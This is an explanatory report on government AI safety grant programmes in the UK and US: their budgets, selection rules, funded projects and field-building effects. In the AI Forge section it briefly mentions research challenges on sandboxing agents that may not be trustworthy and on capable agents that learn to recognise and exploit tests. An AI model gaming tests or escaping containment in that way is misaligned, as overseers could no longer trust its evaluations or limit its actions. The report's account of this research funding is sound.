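# Public research grants for AI safety: how small government programmes build the research field

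## What a public AI safety grant is and why governments give small ones

A research grant is money that a funder gives to a university, company or charity for a project its researchers have proposed. Governments fund a good deal of science this way, and since 2023 several have run grant programmes devoted to AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through faults, misuse or effects on society.

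These programmes are tiny by the standards of public spending. British central government spent £46.8 billion on general grants in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's general grant schemes* (2024). The flagship British fund for one branch of AI safety awarded a little over £27 million in its first round, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and part of that came from companies and philanthropists.

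The individual awards are small too, mostly between tens of thousands and about one million pounds or dollars. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, set its Challenge Fund awards at £50,000 to £200,000, according to the institute's *Grants*. Alignment Project awards ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Many of the smaller awards are seed grants, which fund short projects to test an idea or start a collaboration that could later win larger funding. For comparison, UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, is putting up to £60 million into two AI research labs.

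### How a grant differs from other public money

The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending for Parliament, defines a grant as a transfer of funds, with conditions, that the government expects to further a policy or the public good. *VAT Supply and Consideration*, a manual from the tax authority HMRC, explains that a body that sees a need but decides not to meet it itself can either give another organisation a grant to cover its costs or buy the service from it under a contract.

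US law determines whether a federal agency uses a contract or a grant. The US Code's *Using procurement contracts* requires a contract when the agency's main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit. *Using grant agreements* (2021), also in the US Code, requires a grant when the main purpose is to support a public purpose and the agency does not expect substantial involvement in the work. An agency that does expect substantial involvement uses a cooperative agreement, which the University of Maryland's *Characteristics of Sponsored Project Award Types* (2024) lists as a separate form. Some British AI safety grants would not fit the American definition of a grant well, since AISI can offer Alignment Project grantees an in-house expert to work through ideas with them throughout the project.

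A grant also comes with more conditions than a gift. *Gift or Grant*, a guide from the Medical University of South Carolina, describes a gift as money given with nothing owed in return, while sponsors of grants and contracts may demand audits and detailed reports and may revoke the award. British rules are stricter. The UK government's *Minimum Requirement Six* (2025) requires departments to state in every grant agreement what the recipient may spend the money on, and to be able to recover anything misused or left over. The recipient usually keeps the results of the work. Under the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, researchers own the intellectual property they create, provided they make every reasonable effort to share their findings and release any software under an open-source licence.

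Besides giving grants, governments can buy shares in AI companies or employ scientists directly. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* reported that the state's venture fund invested in OLIX, a company designing AI chips, in July 2026. Such investment suits a firm with something to sell, but does little for a university team that publishes its research for anyone to read. The UK also employs scientists at its AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. An in-house laboratory can answer a minister's question directly, but it can overlook outside researchers it doesn't know. AISI said it gave grants partly to fund groups of which it had "little awareness" or which it had underestimated.

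### What the research covers

"AI safety" is a loose term. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) covers protecting society from present and future harms of AI. Three of the 20 seed-grant projects listed in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* illustrate the range.

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford proposed technical work on defining, testing and certifying safe behaviour in AI agents that operate a computer's operating system. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, proposed a project on how AI systems should handle hard choices. This is close to alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Haris Shuaib of the company Newton's Tree won money for a project on overseeing large language models (the technology behind chatbots) in clinical use.

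Shuaib's project is an example of systemic AI safety, the study of the risks of using AI in hospitals, markets, workplaces and other social systems, beyond those of any single model. A model can pass every laboratory test and still do harm on a ward where nobody checks its output. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* uses the example of cyber-attacks, where testing a model shows whether it can help an attacker, while systemic research examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is and how to reduce that vulnerability.

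The same programme, which had "systemic" in its name, funded all three projects. A programme's name is at best a rough guide to what its researchers do.

### The case for public money

The oldest argument for public research funding comes from economics. A company that pays for research cannot keep all of the benefit, because rivals copy the result or learn from it, so companies do less research than would be good for everyone. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites an estimate, based on three decades of data on American firms, that research and development returned about 60% to society as a whole and around 15% to the firm that paid for it. Safety research seems to fit this pattern, because a reliable way of catching a faulty model would help every developer, including those that did not fund the work.

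But the same economists point out that companies can also do too much research, as when a drug firm spends billions on a slightly improved copy of a rival's product to take its market. The net effect varies by field, so an average over all corporate research does not reveal the return on alignment. Developers also have some commercial reason to pay for safety, since customers avoid products that misbehave. Governments will not necessarily correct a market failure, because, as Bloom and colleagues note, they often know less about a project's quality than firms or investors do. The argument for public funding looks strongest for systemic work. AI developers have little reason to pay for research on a hospital's checking procedures, for example, because their revenue does not come from those procedures.

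Findings about a company's product are easier to trust when the company does not employ the researchers, and at least one leading developer says it wants outside research. "We need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches," said Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, in the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The same press release announced that OpenAI was putting £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million then available. A fund led by a government institute stands between the company and the researcher, which is better than a direct payment, but it is still odd to call the arrangement independent without qualification. A grant also does not by itself give a university team access to unreleased models, which AISI sees through its collaborations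 with the companies.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. If a few firms employ most of the people who understand the problem, regulators and universities have few independent experts to consult. Public grants can also pay to train people outside those firms.

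This argument can also be used against project grants. Van Reenen, in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, warns that grants and tax credits raise demand for researchers without adding to their number. If the supply grows slowly, more funding may raise the same people's pay and produce little extra research. Bloom and colleagues likewise rate direct public funding among the most productive policies in the short run, but consider a larger supply of trained people probably more effective in the long run. A government can also pay for training directly. UKRI has earmarked £2 million at each of its two labs for at least ten doctoral students, or at most £200,000 a student, which is also the maximum for one Challenge Fund project. Researchers trained with public money can still join one of the firms, however.

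These arguments support public spending but give little guidance on the size of each award. The main reason to keep awards small is that nobody knows which lines of research will matter. A funder can learn more from twenty small grants than from one large one, then put more money into whatever looks promising. AISI planned its systemic grants this way, inviting exploratory and proof-of-concept projects. One of its main criteria for the first phase's success was whether these projects pointed to good directions for larger grants.

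### The private competition of 2015

Private donors tried this approach eight years before governments set up dedicated programmes. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then an all-volunteer organisation in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk afterwards promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has described this as the first formal call for proposals in the field. It decided that the good applications deserved more money than was available and added $1,186,000.

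Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each. The amounts varied widely. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of keeping AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. At the lower end, Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* a grant of $49,310, which together with $8,700 from another funder would pay for one part-time researcher for a little over a year. Other winners included Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, with projects on how AI systems might learn what humans value, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted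 AI systems to explain their decisions.

A donor's conditions can shape what gets funded. FLI had to distribute Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same sum each year, so every one-year or two-year project that FLI accepted would have left money unspent in later years. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such restriction, so it made room for shorter projects.

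Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result and described its own part as "early-stage field-building". It had helped to pay for the competition, and FLI staff reviewed its account before publication, so its praise is somewhat less reliable than its complaints.

### How a grant is meant to build a field

Field-building is deliberate work to increase the number and variety of researchers on a topic and to keep them working on it. Grants are supposed to do this through a series of steps, and the process can fail at any of them.

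A public grant starts with a call for proposals, a funder's public invitation to apply for money on a stated topic under stated rules. The UK government's *Guidance for General Grants* makes open competition the default, partly so that departments hear from organisations they would not have thought of. If the call is vague, suitable people may not realise that it is meant for them; some applicants in 2015 told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell which research was eligible. A broad call also encourages relabelling, where applicants use the funder's vocabulary to describe work they had already planned in order to win its money. Tax breaks create much the same temptation, and Bloom and colleagues cite a study that found a good deal of relabelling among Chinese firms after a change in the tax treatment of research.

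Reviewers then score the proposals and the funder makes its awards, but some good applicants may already have withdrawn. In 2015, FLI advised its finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, which pushed budgets down while the paperwork stayed long. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask them why, but it suspected that one reason was the amount of paperwork for such small grants. It suspected this might also help explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning, which was already a leading topic in AI.

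Even a grant to a well-chosen project may add nothing if the work would have gone ahead anyway. The research that happens only because of a grant is called its additionality. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the 2015 projects would have found other funders. AISI's Challenge Fund asks for research that would not otherwise occur, but only the applicant knows whether that is true, and applicants have a financial incentive to say it is.

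After receiving the grant, the principal investigator, who leads the project and is responsible for it, typically hires a postdoctoral researcher, someone with a recent doctorate on a fixed-term contract. This hire may add a person to the field, but not if the only suitable candidate is someone nearby who already works on AI safety. A short grant leaves little time to search more widely, and the projects on AISI's list of systemic grants had 12 months.

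The team publishes its research, and ideally other scientists read the papers and start working on the problem. Open Philanthropy said the biggest risk to its 2015 grant was that the research might not prove useful. It did not expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding, because the full benefits lay in the long-term growth of the field.

Finally, a seed grant needs follow-on funding, because without it the grant pays only for a short job. AISI told applicants in 2024 that its systemic grants would have a second phase, with details to follow. In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. According to the project's website, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends during such a gap has to find another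 employer, which may be outside the field.

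## The United States: the NSF programme on safe learning systems and what followed

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, invited proposals for a new programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its two private partners were Open Philanthropy, which had added money to the 2015 competition, and Good Ventures, a foundation that gives most of its money on Open Philanthropy's advice.

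According to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million, split evenly between the 2023 and 2024 budget years, on about nine projects a year. Teams could apply for a "foundation" grant of up to $800,000 for up to three years, or a "synergy" grant of $800,001 to $1.5 million for up to four. At each deadline NSF expected to fund up to five foundation projects and four synergy projects, which would cost $10 million if every team asked for the maximum.

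Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF, which would pass the money on to the research teams. If that sum counts towards the $20 million, private donors paid for a quarter of the plan, and each of their dollars came with three federal ones. The federal money makes the grant more valuable to a donor only if NSF would otherwise have spent it on something less useful, and NSF already funded a good deal of research on reliable software and control systems.

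### How NSF defined a safe system

NSF used "learning-enabled system" to mean any system that includes machine learning, which is software that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its examples came from medicine, criminal justice, finance and self-driving machines, and it also included general-purpose models that companies later build into many products. NSF wanted to prevent crashes and wrong predictions, but also failures that are harder to notice, such as a system reporting high confidence in conditions it has never encountered or "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last of these is close to what alignment researchers worry about, so an alignment team could have applied.

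NSF was dissatisfied with the usual way of testing such systems, which is to measure a model's performance on a fixed set of examples. Developers learn little from a good score about conditions that the examples leave out. NSF accepted that nobody may be able to verify a system's safety for every possible input, so it asked for evidence from realistic but pessimistic conditions, and for better ways to spot surprises once a system is in use. Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for intelligent systems, seems to have been bolder in public. He described the challenge as developing completely safe software, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors.

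Every proposal needed four separately labelled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it. Suppose that a team wanted to build a safer delivery robot:

- Under "Components", it would describe the parts that learn, such as the software that recognises pedestrians, and explain why they suit the robot.
- Under "Rationale", it would state in plain language what safety means for the robot as a whole, precisely enough for someone to check, and why that matters.
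- Under "Safety Plan", it would list the conditions in which the claim holds, perhaps daylight and dry pavements, and propose an at least partly automated way of measuring how far the robot meets the claim.
- Under "Validation", it would explain how it would test all this in simulations, prototypes and working systems. A synergy project had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

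NSF wanted safety claims to be "end-to-end", meaning roughly that they cover the whole system. If a robot's camera software recognises 99.9% of pedestrians, for example, that doesn't show that the robot will stop in time. The evidence for a claim could be a mathematical proof or analysis confirmed by experiments.

This approach suits physical machines better than chatbots. A robotics team can list the surfaces and weather its robot will meet, but a chatbot's developers can't list everything people will type into it. A harmful answer is also much harder to define mathematically than a collision. NSF allowed for work on language models, but a team doing that work would probably have found the four sections harder to write.

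NSF also said it would not fund applications of existing machine learning methods that ignored safety, or research on learning-enabled systems that did not address their safety at the same time. It ruled out projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. This was sensible, because almost any improvement to an AI system can be presented as a safety improvement.

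The last exclusion is harder to defend. NSF would not fund research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out most work on hackers and on users who trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. NSF gave no reason, though it had a separate programme for computer security. This left out deliberate misuse, which most people now consider a large part of AI safety. Teams could still use "adversarial" methods, in which software searches for the worst conditions a system might meet, and at least two of the winners did.

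### Who could apply and who decided

Only American universities and colleges, and non-profit bodies such as independent research laboratories, could submit proposals. A researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and hold a leading role in at most two awards over the life of the programme. The first deadline was 26 May 2023, three months after the call. That is enough time for a group that already has a method and a robot, but short for someone new to the subject who must find partners and write a fifteen-page proposal with a testing plan.

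Under NSF's 2023 rules, a staff member called a programme officer usually sent each proposal to three to ten outside experts. The experts judged it on NSF's standard criteria (scientific merit and benefit to society) and on the four compulsory sections. The programme officer then made a recommendation to a division director. NSF changed its grant review in 2026.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe this process but had no vote. They could read the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews without the reviewers' names, and NSF would later send them the winners' annual and final reports. NSF barred their employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. Researchers whom Open Philanthropy already funded could apply like anyone else.

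These rules gave the donors less power over individual awards than a private foundation normally has. Any influence they had probably came earlier, when the partners agreed on the programme's purpose, since NSF described it as building on their joint goals. By reading every proposal, a donor could also learn which university groups wanted to work on safety and what they would do with the money, and could then approach the unsuccessful ones itself.

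### The eleven projects of the first round

NSF announced that it was investing $10.9 million in 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. It had planned to fund nine projects per round. *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024) reported the awards in the trade press in the summer of 2024. But *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) had given the same figures the previous December, before the programme's second deadline, so the 11 projects are from the first round only.

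The table sorts the projects by the kind of system they deal with. Some would fit in two categories, especially those that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Type | Projects | Work and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 5 | A supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes (Princeton); machines that adapt to unexpected obstacles (Illinois and South Carolina); a loop between design and use (Pennsylvania and Berkeley); stress tests for self-driving software (Virginia); safety assessment (Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta) |
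| Reinforcement learning | 2 | Methods that come with safety guarantees (Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT (Harvard); checking and enforcing limits on what a model generates (UCLA and Illinois) |
| Power systems | 1 | Safety during rare or unexpected events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) |
| General machine learning | 1 | Detecting data unlike anything the system has met before (Wisconsin-Madison) |

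Physical machines are clearly the main subject of the projects. The Nebraska and Augusta project has a general title, but its description, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid. The Pennsylvania project on reinforcement learning also involves robotics experts, so it could count as a sixth project on machines.

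Only two of the 11 projects were about generative AI. This looks like a poor match for Open Philanthropy's grant, which it listed under potential risks from advanced AI, a concern that now centres on large general-purpose models. Part of the reason is that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three months before the call, and NSF and its partners had presumably begun planning the programme before then. Some of the other research may also apply to language models, because recognising unfamiliar situations is useful for them as well as for cars, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

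The list of winners doesn't show whether few language-model researchers applied or whether reviewers preferred other proposals. In the first case, a funder could rewrite the call to attract more of these researchers. In the second, it could choose different reviewers.

### New researchers or established groups?

NSF wanted to "create a community of researchers" who would both build safe systems and reason rigorously about their safety. It required grant winners to attend an annual meeting and encouraged their students to come. However, the evidence suggests that much of the community that formed was made up of people who were already doing similar work.

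The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory is the clearest case. Its members won a share of one foundation project and one synergy project. In the foundation project, led by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, the researchers train a robot before release to cope with problems they can predict. Once the robot is in use, it monitors for problems they did not predict and collects data on them, which the researchers use to improve the next design. Matni and Pappas planned to test the method on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue setting.

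Matni told Mallon that there were "lots of notions of what end-to-end safety could mean". Some people would use the phrase for a guarantee about a whole system, but his team used it for the whole process from design to use. That usage is reasonable, but it shows how much freedom applicants had to fit NSF's central term to the research they wanted to do. Matni also said that people were already trying versions of the proposal "ad hoc all over the place", and that the grant was a chance to make the process systematic.

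The Illinois project has a similar background. According to Tucker's report for the University of Illinois, Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical engineering, leads it with a computer scientist at her university and Xiaofeng Wang of the University of South Carolina, a former postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory. The team calls its system "Data-enabled Simplex". Simplex is an older control engineering design in which a simple controller that engineers trust takes over when a more complicated one misbehaves.

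None of this proves that researchers relabelled existing work. Adding machine learning to a control system creates new problems, and control engineers are well placed to work on them. Matni and Pappas also wanted a quantitative theory of which data a robot can learn most from about safety, since it may learn more from one slip on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground. Matni said no such theory existed. That part of the project looks like new research, though the pair might have done it with other funding.

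The answer also depends on what counts as new. Control engineers have worked on the safety of aircraft and power stations for decades, but many were new to AI safety as a field with its own funders and conferences. NSF brought them in partly by defining the field to include work they already did. This is a quick and sensible way to build a community for a funder that wants safer robots, but it is less useful to one worried about advanced general-purpose AI unless some of these researchers later turn to such systems.

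The first round seems mostly to have extended existing work on control and on verification, which uses mathematics or systematic checks to show that a system meets its specification. The evidence for this is mainly the project descriptions and two teams whose backgrounds are easy to trace. A proper test would compare what all the winners published before and after their grants with the publications of applicants who narrowly missed out.

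### What the programme spent and produced

NSF spent at least $10.9 million on the programme, the total for the first round. It set a second deadline for January 2024 and made at least one more award. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, lists a project called *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. The project carries the programme's initials but is not among the 11 first-round awards, so it probably comes from the second round. If NSF spent the full $10 million it had planned for that round, the programme's total would be about $21 million.

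Final results are only now coming due. A three-year grant that began in late 2023 ends around the end of 2026, and a four-year grant ends a year later. The principal investigator then has 120 days to submit a final report and a short public summary, which NSF posts unedited. These summaries will usefully list what the teams did, but researchers rarely report that their own work failed.

NSF would consider the programme successful if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable surroundings, and could back up the explanation with rigorous evidence. That is a more ambitious test than counting papers. Most of those developers work in companies, outside the universities that received the money, so applying the test would mean finding out whether engineers at a car or robot manufacturer had adopted any of the methods.

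NSF has since archived the call. The programme ended as planned after two budget years, but a research community takes longer than that to establish itself. American public funding for AI safety research has continued through other routes, two of which differ sharply in award size and in what the funders want from researchers.

### Seed grants through TRAILS

The University of Maryland leads the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a partnership with George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell universities. TRAILS began in 2023, alongside the NSF programme, with a $20 million award from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It gives part of this money to researchers as seed grants.

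In August 2026 the institute announced a fourth round of seed grants, as Ventsias (2026) reported for the University of Maryland. Five projects shared just over $515,000, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. The average grant was about $103,000, roughly a tenth of the average in NSF's first round. The whole round cost less than 3% of the institute's federal award.

Most of the projects belong to systemic AI safety. David Broniatowski of George Washington University and Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell, will study why people react differently to the same AI failure, and whether explanations that fit a person's values restore trust better than technical detail does. Another team will examine how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C. apply broad AI principles in their daily work. Two language researchers at the University of Maryland will analyse how people express trust in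 AI when they answer survey questions in their own words.

The other two projects are further from this theme. Nan Wu and Peng Wei of George Washington University want to help autonomous drones make safer predictions in cities, and will test their system in simulations of hazards such as changing light and unexpected obstacles. Their project could have gone to NSF's earlier programme with few changes. A team from Morgan State and Maryland will design a four-course certificate in the responsible use of AI in public health, and students will help write the curriculum. This is closer to teaching than research, though it may bring people into the field who don't read AI papers.

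The seed grants seem to reach people whom a million-dollar competition would miss. Of the 12 researchers that Ventsias names, six have "assistant" in their job title and a seventh is a postdoctoral researcher. Their subjects include public health, linguistics and public policy, and three of the five teams have members from two universities. A junior academic in public health would have had trouble writing NSF's section on safety guarantees, but can reasonably ask for $100,000 to try out an idea.

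But all of the money in this round went to the institute's own four universities, and Broniatowski is its deputy director. Even if one of the institute's leaders is the best person for the project, an outsider will wonder how open the competition was. The UK government's preference for open competition is meant to address this problem.

After three earlier rounds, the obvious measure of success for these seed grants is how much outside money the teams have since won. Ventsias gives no such figure. The article is the university's own announcement and would have been a natural place to mention a large follow-on grant, but the omission is only weak evidence that no team has won one. Competitions for bigger awards can take a year or more, and a university writer may not have asked.

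### AI Forge: safety research for national security

The other route is through the military. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for a research programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. It wanted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky long-term research for the US military, to lead it in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST.

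DARPA and NSF launched the AI Forge programme on 1 June 2026, almost two and a half years after the last deadline for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), justified the programme with a version of the market-failure argument: companies neglect many problems that matter for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. The programme is meant to bring universities together with the companies that build the most advanced models and the agencies that want to use them.

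The accompanying report, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), defines the three topics. Interpretability is the science of making an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. AI control covers techniques for building systems that reliably do what humans intend, and it overlaps heavily with alignment. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly under deliberate attack. NSF had excluded that kind of work in 2023, but three years later it was helping to run a programme that included it as a main topic.

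The report listed 15 research challenges, several of which would look familiar to an alignment researcher. One is finding the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals. Another concerns secure sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do in case it is not trustworthy. A third concerns tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use, because a capable agent may learn to recognise and exploit a test.

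AI Forge is therefore closer than the 2023 programme to current worries about advanced AI, but its purpose is narrower because DARPA wants reliable AI for warfare and intelligence. The same sandbox could protect a hospital, and DARPA expects the results to help industry as well, but military users helped to choose the questions. Companies also helped, since DARPA drew the challenges partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

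The companies' involvement will give university teams access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power, which an ordinary grant rarely provides. It also gives the firms influence over research on their own products. On its *AI Forge* programme page, DARPA offers companies more credibility in national security and a chance to help shape how future AI systems are verified. Britain's Alignment Project takes company money, which raises a related question about independence.

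Some people in the alignment community welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the alignment researchers' web forum LessWrong, shared a letter from the programme's manager at DARPA, Matthew Marge. The post called the programme's work a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. Researchers who object to military AI would presumably see that as a reason not to take part.

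### AI Forge's money and rules

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA planned to fund several projects a year, each receiving $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The organisers then capped first-cycle budgets at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Teams estimate their computing needs separately and exclude cloud computing costs from the main total.

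The larger NSF grants had the same ceiling of $1.5 million, but could spread it over up to four years. An AI Forge team can therefore spend about four times as much per year. This suits a group that can put several experienced people on a problem at once, but is much less suitable for training a doctoral student, who needs several years of support.

A Department of War press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts AI Forge at $40 million but does not give the period covered. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) At the first cycle's maximum per project, $40 million would pay for 26 projects if none of it went on administration or computing.

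Only US universities, including military academies, can lead a project. Each may submit one five-page proposal per cycle, on a single challenge, with a letter of endorsement from the university's administration. If a university sends more than one, the organisers consider only the first that meets the rules. This gives a small college as many entries as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it keeps the number of proposals manageable. But researchers at a large university must first compete with their colleagues, and a well-connected professor may have an advantage over a newcomer with a better idea.

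The principal investigator and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can work on a project but need approval before taking part in the pitch stage, and permanent residents must complete the same forms. Many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in American computer science come from abroad, so these rules bar much of the next generation from leading projects. NSF's 2023 call set conditions on institutions but had no citizenship rule.

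Selection looks more like a contest for start-up funding than ordinary scientific review. Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation that administers the programme, collects the proposals and sends them to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, so the money is not a grant in the strict American sense. The winning teams have 12 months to do the research and must demonstrate their results to the council. They are expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which should let outside researchers use it.

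Universities were keen, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to a request for information that was open for only three weeks. The responses show how many institutions want the money, or at least the option of it, but some may have few people who have ever worked on AI safety, since an administrator can express interest on a university's behalf.

The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. After it closed, the programme's website still listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The organisers have rewritten the research agenda for the second cycle, as they plan to do every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth topic, AI assurance, which includes checking AI-produced scientific results that are beyond any human's expertise. One of the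 new control challenges concerns AI systems that do research on their own. The organisers promised a schedule for the next stage on 23 October 2026.

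## The United Kingdom's Systemic AI Safety Grants: twenty projects on AI in society

With its first grant programme, AISI wanted to find out what might go wrong when hospitals, courts, banks and employers come to rely on AI, whereas NSF wanted evidence that a particular robot or piece of software was safe.

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme and its funding of up to £8.5 million at an AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gives the example of research on curbing fake images through the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was due to join AISI on secondment and lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, an AISI research director.

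The government first called the awards "fast grants", but applications did not open until nearly five months later, after a general election. The new Labour government then announced the details, as Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported. It set aside £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, each receiving up to £200,000, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The rest of the £8.5 million would follow in later phases.

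After that the programme moved quickly. Applications opened on 15 October 2024 and closed six weeks later, whereas NSF had allowed three months for writing proposals. Projects were due to start on 5 February 2025. AISI kept the paperwork light by asking for only a rough budget at first. Teams shortlisted in mid-December then had until 9 January to produce a detailed one.

The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also justified the programme in a slightly different way. He said his focus was on speeding up AI adoption, and that the grants would help by building public trust. Safety research can build trust, but a good study may also show that an organisation should not adopt a system.

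### What the first phase was for

The AI Security Institute set three goals for the first phase:

- to develop an initial understanding of the risks of using frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, in important sectors
- to build a wider research community working on those risks
- to identify promising ways of reducing them, which later phases could support

The first and third goals were meant to guide later spending, so the first phase makes most sense as half of a larger plan.

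The second goal is field-building. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had put this more ambitiously in *Systemic Safety Grants*, the official listing of the call, where it hoped to "found a new field of research". It required the winners to meet regularly and present unfinished work to each other, and it offered them computing resources and contact with specialists. One of its tests of success was whether the group came to share an understanding of what systemic AI safety is. That is a reasonable aim for people who have never worked together, but it is hard to measure, and success would be easy to claim.

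AISI invited applications from researchers in any field and at any career stage. They could work for a university, company, charity or public body, whereas NSF had accepted proposals only from universities and non-profit organisations. The project leader had to be based in the UK, but up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Each person could lead one application and co-lead one other. AISI did not limit the number of applications from a single institution.

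### From 300 applications to 20 awards

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications. Two parts of UKRI ran the assessment: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and AISI then picked 20.

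| Step | Remaining | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 300 | – |
| Shortlist, after outside review | 82 | About 27% of applications |
| Awards, after the panel and AISI's choice | 20 | About 24% of the shortlist |

Just under 7% of applications succeeded, or about one in 15, compared with roughly one in eight in the private competition of 2015. More than three-quarters of the rejections came at the first step, so the outside reviewers influenced the result more than the order of the steps might suggest.

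The AI Safety Institute (AISI) told applicants that it might use "partial randomisation" to draw up the shortlist. Funders who do this usually draw lots among proposals of similar quality, because reviewers can spot very good and very bad proposals but are poor at ranking the ones in between. AISI did not mention a lottery when it announced the winners.

Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, chaired the panel. In May 2024 the government had named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a partner in running the programme, but AISI no longer listed it as one in October. Turing researchers won one of the 20 awards, which could have posed a conflict of interest if the institute had still been a partner.

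AISI reserved the final decision for itself, based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives". This rule makes sense because a panel that scores proposals one at a time might put four studies of deepfakes in its top ten, and a funder trying to map risks across society would not want all four. AISI also knew what its own scientists were already working on.

Officials also make the final decisions at NSF, but NSF exists to fund research, while AISI is part of the government department responsible for promoting AI. A proposal that might embarrass a government AI project could fail at the final step, and the applicants could not tell whether the objection was scientific. Nothing suggests that this happened. One of the winning projects examines the risks of AI in local government and another works with trade unions, so AISI evidently did not avoid every awkward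 subject. But its announcement does not include the panel's ranking, and AISI could easily have settled the matter by publishing even the number of times it departed from that ranking.

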